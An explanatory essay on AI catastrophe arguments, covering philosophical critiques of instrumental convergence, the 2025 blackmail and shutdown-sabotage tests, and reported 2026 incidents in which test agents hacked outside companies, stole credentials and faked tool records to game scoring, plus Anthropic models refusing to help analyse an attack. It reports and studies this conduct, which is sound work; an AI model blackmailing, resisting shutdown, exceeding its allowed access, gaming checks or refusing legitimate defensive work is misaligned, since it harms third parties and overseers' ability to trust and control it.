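In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants many of Bostrom's assumptions. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices she is likely to make if she is perfectly rational. In his model, there is no reason to expect Sia to like one outcome more than another, and knowing how much she likes some outcomes doesn't help predict how much she likes the rest. So in any single choice between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one preserves her life and the other ends it. Biases appear only when she has more than two options or makes a series of choices.

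Gallow finds three such tendencies. Sia leans towards actions that leave less to chance. The expected value of a gamble is an average over many outcomes, and averages of random numbers tend to fall near the middle, so a gamble is seldom the best option or the worst. The effect can be modest. In his example with three actions, she chooses them with probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 per cent. Sia also leans towards keeping her desires. Suppose she would certainly pick A with new desires, but could pick A or B with her present ones. She is comparing one outcome with the better of two, so if the values all come from the same distribution, she will keep her desires two times in three.

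The remaining bias is towards choices that lead to more choices. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. On the first day she compares one prize with the best of all the later ones, so she will probably wait. This is the two-button case with prizes in place of doors, so Gallow and Turner's group agree about the mathematics, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias towards survival. He offers Sia a safe option that ends the game, or a round of Russian roulette after which, if she lives, she can choose again. Since roulette leads to more choices, a Sia with random desires may well play. It is also unclear that getting rid of humans would give her more choices, because other agents tend to force decisions on her.

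He adds that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, argues that rationality doesn't require even the desire to keep one's desires, which Gallow considers the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. An agent is irrational if it has a goal and fails to take the means to it. But an agent that drops its goal no longer has it, so on the paper's account it hasn't failed in this way. The argument may be right about rationality, but it is less reassuring as a forecast, because a machine that dropped its goals halfway through would be bad at long projects, and developers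 would train it to keep them.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis against Gallow and Thorstad. He doubts that exploitation by others would force any capable machine to become a textbook rational agent, but he assumes such an agent to see what follows. In his model, an agent has more power in one position than in another if it could bring about everything it could in the other position, and more. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If the extra possibilities extend in every direction, as they roughly would with more money or computing power, the agent is almost certain to choose that position and will accept some risk to get there. Staying alive roughly counts as having more power, since a living agent can choose to do nothing and so bring about whatever its death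 would have. Tarsney differs from Gallow largely because Gallow's Sia may care whether she is idle or dead even when the world looks the same afterwards.

Most real choices are less clear, because they open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that in such cases no ranking of positions by power can predict the choice without information about the agent's goals. In a version of his example with four outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is content with three of the outcomes and hates one prefers the first position, which makes an acceptable outcome certain instead of giving it a probability of 5/6. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, which gives that outcome a probability of 1/2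 instead of 1/3. Neither position is simply more powerful, and a machine's choice between them depends on how its likes and dislikes are distributed.

The thesis predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney shows that the prospect of such power would tempt most agents, unless they already expect to do very well without it or would lose a lot by trying. The thesis predicts relatively little in a world where many powerful parties keep each other in check, as people and states do now. So the case for a conflict of interest depends partly on whether machines could defeat humanity.

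### From random goals to trained ones

Thorstad's main objection to the theorem is that developers don't choose goals at random. He gives the example of choosing whether to help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, outcomes he would value at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these numbers to the four acts, 18 make a crime the best choice. The agent with the buttons avoids shutdown in the same proportion of cases, three in four. But Thorstad's upbringing didn't assign his values at random, so the count doesn't show that he was likely to become a criminal. He argues that training doesn't assign a machine's values at random either, even when it is far from perfect.

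Thorstad also shows that the result depends on how the modeller counts states. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can wander through but never leave, each as harmless as counting sheep. In the small case, with nine such states and three doors, Dreamland would be the best choice nine times in twelve. If counting states predicts behaviour, engineers have an easy way to make agents retire. If a clever agent would instead see that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them alike, counting states doesn't predict behaviour, which also undermines the original result. Thorstad expects many of his objections to apply to later theorems built on the same model, including one about trained agents by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár.

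These objections are convincing if the theorem is taken as a forecast. It describes what to expect when we know nothing about a machine's goals, but people always know something about them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The theorem does explain why a carelessly chosen goal would often give a machine a reason to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad then disputes the informal argument that trained machines will have goals bad enough to be dangerous. He accepts that their goals will be somewhat wrong. A machine that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but harmless. Danger requires a much bigger error, such as caring far too little about whether humans are disempowered, or valuing something else so highly that it outweighs everything else. The known errors are much smaller. One agent trained to open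 chests with keys came to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks that such mistakes become rarer as systems learn from broader experience, and that a system trained on as much text as a language model is unlikely to make them.

Thorstad tested this on an example of Russell's, in which a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do that, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence of how the model would act, because chatbots that could also answer hypothetical questions correctly still flattered users on the edge of psychosis.

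Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, disputes an earlier step, the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would help with almost any goal. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up an umbrella, but not if the umbrella is full of holes. Bostrom therefore needs to explain what counts as promoting a goal. Sharadin considers two accounts, one based on probability and the other on how well an act fits a goal, and argues that neither supports the claim about resources. If he is right, Bostrom hasn't shown that almost every machine would have a reason to acquire extreme amounts of them. Some machines could still have such a reason, though, and one would be enough to cause trouble.

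Sharadin also points out that philosophers have used arguments of this kind to reach much more optimistic conclusions. On a common reading, Kant held that people will sometimes need help whatever their goals are, so everyone has a reason to want a world in which people help each other. This argument works because people are too limited to manage alone. Butler's machines had the same reason to be kind, since they relied on humans to feed and repair them, but a machine that never needed human help would lack that reason.

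Gallow and Thorstad both conclude that the argument needs facts about the machines themselves, and its defenders can reply that training supplies them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training for success produces persistence, and the same reasoning applies to resources. A system that secures money and access early in a long, open-ended project will score better than one that loses either halfway through and fails. This is true of projects as different as a drug trial and a piece of software, so successful attempts at both share the habits of staying in operation and keeping resources in reserve. Training strengthens whatever successful attempts have in common. The resulting goals and habits would then be far from random, and they would be the ones for which the argument holds.

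This reply makes it considerably more plausible that machines will pursue resources, but it gives less support to the last step of the argument. Most projects have a budget and a deadline, and developers can penalise a system that exceeds either. A system then gains from taking more than its allowance only if nobody notices or if the task rewards the extra. Training may teach restraint or concealment, depending on how well people can check the work, and checking gets harder as projects get longer.

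### Some resources or all of them

Gallow gives the example of a machine, Sia, whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Acquiring advanced technology or hoarding resources would only delay the milk. Sia's goal is bounded, meaning that a limited amount of resources achieves it fully, or so nearly that more would make little difference. A goal is unbounded if more resources always allow substantially more of it to be achieved. A machine for which every new paperclip is worth as much as the last has an unbounded goal.

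The difference matters most when a machine has to decide whether to take a risk. Suppose a paperclip maximiser can make a million paperclips under human supervision, a billion billion if it seizes control, and none if it tries and fails. If its goal is unbounded, the attempt has the higher expected value as soon as the chance of success exceeds one in a trillion. Now suppose the machine wants only a million paperclips and is 99.9 per cent sure of making them under supervision. It would gain from attempting a takeover only if the attempt raised that chance.

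Bostrom doubts that limits of this kind make a machine safe. Davis reports, with some sarcasm, that Bostrom expects a machine ordered to make exactly one million paperclips to make them and then exhaust the resources of the universe checking its count. Suppose that the machine starts with a 1 per cent chance of having miscounted, and that each check halves that chance. The tenth check improves its chances by only about a thousandth of a percentage point, but a machine that cares about nothing else has no reason to stop there unless checking carries some risk. A risk of more than about one in 100,000 of losing the paperclips would outweigh the benefit of the tenth check, and a fight with humanity is surely riskier than that. A bounded goal therefore gives little protection against a machine that could take over at no risk to itself, but it removes nearly all the motive to attempt a takeover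 that might fail.

Davis advises against writing any program that acts as if it may use the world's resources without limit. This is good advice, but people want open-ended things such as profit and scientific discovery, and they will be tempted to ask machines for as much of them as possible. The advice also covers only the goals that developers choose, so it would not limit a goal that a machine acquired in training without anyone choosing it.

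A machine can seek a great deal of power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines some friends ordering a pizza, who all like the same toppings but would go along with any other suggestion. Each of them has absolute power over the order, and nobody has lost any. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, and Tarsney leaves it to others to work out when one agent's gain has to be another's loss. When one agent takes more energy or land, there is often less for others. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the point that an AI might still not want power strongly enough to seek human extinction. They compare it to a state that seeks power without obliterating its competitors, because it gives at least a modest weight to the welfare of people in other countries. To spare people for that reason, a machine with an unbounded goal, such as making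 as many paperclips as possible, would have to value their welfare more than all the paperclips it could make from what they need to live.

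## What AI systems have done so far

Until 2025, most of the evidence about machines with independent goals came from game-playing programs and thought experiments. Companies now use language models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, for example by sending email or running code. Researchers have tested whether these agents would act against the people in charge of them. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had unexpectedly broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

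### Tests from 2025

People still argue over the tests of 2025, although several generations of models have followed the ones tested. In June 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested whether an agent would harm its operator when the operator stood in the way of its task. The agent handled email at a fictional company and had instructions to promote American industry. It learned from the messages that the company was changing its strategy, that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon, and that the executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. The study covered sixteen models, and models from every developer misbehaved in at least some runs.

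The set-up was contrived, as Lynch and colleagues acknowledged. It left the agent few other ways to protect its task, and it put the affair right next to the threat, as a novelist might. They knew of no such case in ordinary use. But Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those where it wrote that it was in a test. If it had only been acting out a story, it would probably have used blackmail more often when it wrote that it was in a test, although what a model writes about its situation does not reliably show how it treats that situation.

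In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether a model would let someone switch it off before it had finished its work. The model solved easy maths problems and learned partway through that its computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 out of 100 runs when its instructions told it to allow the shutdown, and far more often without that instruction. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, because the model had also been told to finish the problems. When they told the models that shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Palisade's later paper covered thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Several models still interfered despite an explicit instruction not to, and one did so in up to 97 per cent of trials in some conditions.

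It is harder to explain away the behaviour of the models that ignored clear instructions than of those that complied once the order was reworded, but even they were trying to finish a set of maths problems. The same pattern appears in newer models. In a 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called it the best-aligned model the company had released, but found that it sometimes took concerning actions to get round obstacles when completing a task.

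### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a test called ExploitGym. Each of its 898 tasks gives the model a program with a known flaw, which the model must turn into a working attack. The model proves it has succeeded by retrieving a secret string called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents with reduced safeguards to measure their full abilities, and tried to isolate them from the internet and from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past these controls and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

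OpenAI let three outside researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examine about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days on an improvised message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

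The agents were trying to pass their test. Many had tasks that were probably impossible: before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without carrying out the attacks. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and concluded that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the flag. They therefore set out to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it, and hoped that Hugging Face held useful records. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and didn't have time to check the results in detail:

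| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring system, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents were wrong about the scoring. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. OpenAI notes that the agents' effort did not improve their scores.

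These models write out their reasoning as they work, and the transcripts show that many agents knew they had gone beyond their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Over 90 per cent of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack took part. A few refused, including one that called the break-in "clearly unethical". Another agent vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this manipulative. Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to.

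The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and took login credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, though OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until July 20, although an internal team had noticed activity on an earlier message board in late May. On June 27, staff had traced another alert to an ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because their safeguards treated analysing an attack the same as launching one, so Hugging Face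 used a Chinese model.

OpenAI attributes much of the behaviour to training. It had sometimes rewarded agents for results they reached by cheating, as with the game-playing agents that circled for points. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it and received a reward, which reinforced the cheating. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Both traits are useful in ordinary work, but together they produced a large group of agents that would not give up on impossible tasks.

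The outside investigation had limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove confidential material, although the researchers say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They spent six days on the premises and had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had also powered some of the attackers, and the researchers could not rule out that it misled them. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

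### The Anthropic incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations. Each time, the model had been told to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. Its instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the connection open. The models also ran without the usual safeguards against misuse.

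Three models were involved, and they responded differently to evidence that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share its name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it carried on. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
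- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package in a public library, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then stole and used. Early in the run the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks said 2026.
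- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real and had nothing to do with the test.

Anthropic wrote in July that it had seen no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The models had done what the test asked, mostly while wrongly believing that nothing was real. The company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic's later *Improving our alignment and security efforts* still attributes the incidents to poor operational security, but adds two alignment problems, which it calls motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. The revision is justified, since a false belief cannot explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real.

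More cases came to light in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered outside systems in January. Veiga (2026) reports in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* that Meta disclosed a similar case. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found deceptive behaviour and harmful activity by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in its own testing. Anthropic says that the institute had deliberately given one of these models, Mythos 5, internet access and that the model took a series of unauthorised actions. The mistake about the connection that played a large part in Anthropic's own incidents therefore can't explain this one.

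### Why this was not a war

These incidents caused real damage to organisations that had no part in the tests, but nobody reported any violence. The agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face because they thought it might hold clues about a test, not because they had any grievance against it. They lied and hid what they had done, but almost entirely to get past automated checks. In at least 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had faked tool records, all of them small experiments aimed at the scoring system. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that agents had tried to hide from people, though they could not rule out stronger cases.

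The agents did not fight to keep their position either. Many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment on July 12, probably because an outside process ended their runs. When Hugging Face locked out the rest a day later, one agent mistook the lockout for an overloaded service and decided to wait.

People did not lose control of the systems either, since OpenAI shut down the test and later the research model. But OpenAI had failed to notice what was happening for days, and the ability to stop a system is of little use to people who don't know they need to. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts advised on, came out before the July incidents. It found early signs of some relevant abilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control, as Veiga reports. Russell, who takes the long-term danger very seriously, told AFP that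 fears for human survival are not about current systems, according to Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*.

### Early signs, excessive zeal or role-play

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, expects worse to follow. He said in Reuters' *Claude AI hacked three companies during tests* (2026) that smarter models will be better at cheating and lying. The transcripts support this view in several respects. Agents pursued an aim nobody had intended, knew they had exceeded their task, and kept working around obstacles for days. Two thirds of the sampled agents wanted infrastructure or credentials that might be generally useful, as one would expect from instrumental convergence.

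Some agents have acted against their own survival, the first item on Bostrom's list, by deliberately ending or risking their own runs so that others could learn how the scoring worked. One went ahead after another agent asked it to accept "permadeath", a gaming term for a death with no second chance. These agents usually had little working time left or believed that they had already failed, so they had less to lose than it might seem. They also expected the information to help the group. Even so, their behavior is hard to reconcile with the idea that today's agents have a strong drive to preserve themselves.

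ExploitGym told the agents to use one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. An agent that was merely overeager to do the assigned task would have kept working on that flaw. The aim of getting a passing score by any means predicts much better what most of them did, and some went further, leaving their own tasks to help the group. If an agent's aim is whatever best predicts its behaviour, these agents had an unintended one, at least in this setting.

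The aim appears to have depended heavily on circumstances. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, their tendency to break into outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. A low rate can still matter when a company runs many agents. If half of 10,000 agents misbehaved without the added instructions and software, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 50 that did, and a single agent started the main message board.

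Zeal explains Anthropic's incidents better than independent goals do. Anthropic's models had orders to break into something, no clear limits on where to look, and a false assurance that everything was simulated. But a machine can have both zeal and independent goals, as Russell's coffee robot does when it ignores an order to stop. Opus 4.7 came close to this when it kept attacking a company it had recognised as real, but nobody had told it to stop.

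The most sceptical view is that researchers have read motives into behaviour that doesn't show them. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers then reported that chimpanzees could form sentences in sign language. But when the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that Nim was largely copying signs his teachers had just made. Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in the AI research, including reliance on striking anecdotes, weak controls and a readiness to describe outputs in terms of wants and beliefs. They conclude that better experiments are needed to show the danger, not that it is imaginary.

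Their criticism applies well to the blackmail study, where researchers wrote the plot and a language model continued it in the way it seemed to call for. It is less convincing for the July incidents, since nobody wrote a story in which agents attacked Hugging Face. Even there, the agents' talk of swarms and sacrifice may come more from science fiction in their training text than from anything like loyalty. Relying on anecdotes is also still risky, because an AI system picked out many of the quotations that the investigators read. But the agents did copy files and steal credentials, and the damage was the same whether they were role-playing or sincere.

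On balance, the OpenAI incident is an example of training producing an unintended aim, but that aim was to pass a test. Anthropic's cases resulted more from a mistaken understanding of the situation, combined with too little readiness to stop. The war scenario requires a system with ambitions beyond its task, and neither company's examples show one.

### What would tell the readings apart

Researchers could give agents an impossible task and an honest way to end it, such as full credit for reporting that it can't be done. An agent that aims only to score well should report the problem and stop, while one with another use for the access it has gained would have a reason to continue. OpenAI is now training its models to recognise broken tasks and stop safely. This is sensible, but it will make the experiment less informative, because a model might learn to stop in such cases and still keep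 any other aims it has.

In a better test, researchers would let the agents collect credentials in a sealed copy of the internet, then cancel the task halfway and tell them that their scores were final. If the agents lost interest in the credentials, these were only a means to the score. The July transcripts hint at this, since one leading coordinator seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face after finding no connection between it and the programs in its test. If the agents instead kept gathering access, an aim would have outlasted the task, and the early-signs reading would become much stronger.

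To test whether a model is role-playing, researchers need to vary how real the situation seems while keeping the task the same. A model that misbehaves only when it thinks the setting is fictional has a different fault from one that also misbehaves when it has good evidence of real victims. Anthropic's three models each responded differently to such evidence, but six runs with different targets are far too few to compare them. Anthropic has given METR access to a wider set of transcripts for an independent investigation, which may help. Experiments of this kind will get harder as models become better at recognising tests, since they may behave well only because they know they are being watched.

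Finally, researchers could look for agents that share an aim nobody gave them, even though their tasks are unrelated. That would be much more worrying than the behavior OpenAI has described, in which agents used similar means to do different tasks. During training, one agent tried to get online to finish a spreadsheet, and another took full control of its computer to change the time on a social media post.

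## Whether machines could defeat humanity

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got past the defences of two technology companies, but they could not keep going once somebody ended their runs. Machines that could defeat humanity would need at least four things:

- enough ability to outplan the people and governments opposing them, in strategy, persuasion and engineering as well as in code;
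- enough copies working towards the same end;
- a way to act in the physical world, through robots or weapons, or through people whom they pay, deceive or threaten;
- a way to stay powered, repaired and supplied with chips without human labour.

Today's systems come closest to having enough copies. A company with the hardware to train a model can usually run a great many copies of it, and hundreds of agents worked together in the July attack. Today's systems are furthest from surviving without human labour. The most advanced chips depend on machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, knows how to make, and a data centre loses power if enough power station workers stay at home. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes imagined futures in which almost everyone dies. In one, privately owned robots mine and manufacture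 enough by 2029 to build more robots, though no such industry exists yet.

Machines would have defeated humanity if they killed everyone, but also if everyone survived and nobody could overrule them. The second outcome would take less force than killing eight billion people.

### The intelligence explosion

Machines would gain the ability to defeat humanity fastest through the feedback loop that Good called the intelligence explosion. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, expects that systems produced by such a loop could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

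In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the loop into an equation:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is how much skilled effort goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once a system does most of the work of improving itself, each improvement adds to the optimisation power available for the next. But recalcitrance may also rise as the easy improvements run out, so whether progress speeds up depends on which of the two grows faster.

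Suppose a system takes twelve months to double its speed at research. The next doubling will be faster if it takes less than twice as much work, and slower if it takes more. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the one before, the next takes nine months and the one after that less than seven. Continuing the pattern would fit infinitely many doublings into four years, though physical limits would intervene. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the one before, the next two take eighteen and twenty-seven months, and later ones take even longer, so there is no intelligence explosion.

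Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), gives several reasons to expect that machines' self-improvement would slow down. Good ideas get harder to find. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, now takes about eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Extra computing power also brings diminishing returns. In chess, exponential growth in hardware has produced only linear gains in playing strength. Transistors cannot shrink forever. The slowest part of research also limits its overall speed. If half of the time goes to waiting for experiments, machines that did the rest instantly would only double the pace. Thorstad adds that the singularity hypothesis is an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, which its most careful defenders, Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers, don't supply.

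These are good reasons to doubt that the loop could run for very long, but they are weaker against a short burst. If ten doublings were enough to put machines far ahead of people, the machines could still be dangerous after the loop stopped.

### The record of 2026

METR publishes the best-known measure of how fast AI systems are gaining ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time, and found that it had been doubling about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, or just over four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at about 3.6 months by November 2026, when public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on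 new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued, the horizon would pass 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in just under two years.

That number is startling, but it has wide error bars and rests on a narrow choice of tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for a single model. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A campaign against humanity would depend heavily on judgement of this kind, and nobody could practise it against an automatic scorer.

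*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares METR's benchmark with work inside AI companies. Naam calculates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on the benchmark are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of the gap arises because a specialist who knows a project works faster than the skilled outsiders whom METR times. Naam also finds that the gap is growing.

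METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating whether this progress speeds up further progress. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far about an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's index of test results showed its models improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. It gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at as much as twelvefold.

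The finding surprised people who follow the field closely. Ryan Greenblatt, another of the Hugging Face investigators, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.) But outsiders can't check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The index covers tasks that are easy to score, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

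OpenAI published more data and found that, on a similar measure, its rate of progress had risen only slightly, as Mother Jones reports. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks worth two to four hours of human work in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users. They still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and work that looks finished often contains errors that take people a long time to fix, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

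AI already does a substantial share of AI research, mostly under human direction, and it probably speeds that research up. This doesn't refute Thorstad, because an explosion requires the pace to keep rising. A doubled pace would be expected if machines had taken over half of the work and the other half had stayed as slow as ever. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but said that it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times and wasn't confident. The fourth premise of the machine-war argument, that the machines could win, doesn't strictly need an explosion. Steady progress at the present rate would still make AI systems much more capable, but with more warning and with more rival systems existing at the same time.

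### One dominant system or many rivals

The speed of progress determines whether one system could gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. If a developer is three months ahead of its closest competitor and capability, however one measures it, doubles every four months, its system is about 1.7 times as capable as its rival's. If the leader's capability instead doubles every week during an intelligence explosion, the same three months allow thirteen doublings, which make its system about 8,000 times as capable as that of a competitor that has stood still. Bostrom thinks that an AI with such a lead could establish what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

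A large lead doesn't always bring domination. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the Soviet Union, partly because it had few bombs and partly because its leaders and voters did not want another war. Bostrom answers that a machine might have no such scruples or internal disagreements. He may be right, but the machine would still face a shortage of bombs or their equivalent, because building ten thousand copies of a better weapon would take it much longer than designing one.

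When many systems have similar strength, each has to take the others into account, and people can use some of them to watch or resist the rest. No developer seems to have a commanding lead at present. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to catching up with the frontier. But having many systems protects people only if the systems actually compete. Copies of one model share whatever goals training gave it, so a thousand copies in a thousand companies might act together instead of competing. In July, many agents with separate tasks found it useful to cooperate, though no one had told them to.

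People could also die in a war that machines fight against each other rather than against humanity. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, states give fleets of drones fixed rules for retaliation. Each attack triggers a larger response, and the drones keep fighting as the states' populations die out. Critch and Tsimerman blame the states, because people chose the rules. The drones pursue no independent goals, but the story shows that a balance between powerful systems may not keep anyone safe.

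### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove their hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They did not count a collapse of civilisation with survivors as extinction.

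RAND's researchers examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. They concluded that if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, the result would be a cataclysm, but some people would probably survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter because humans are so numerous and widely scattered. They also thought that strict safeguards currently prevent AI from causing a nuclear launch, although this could change if governments bring AI into their decisions about nuclear weapons, according to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*.

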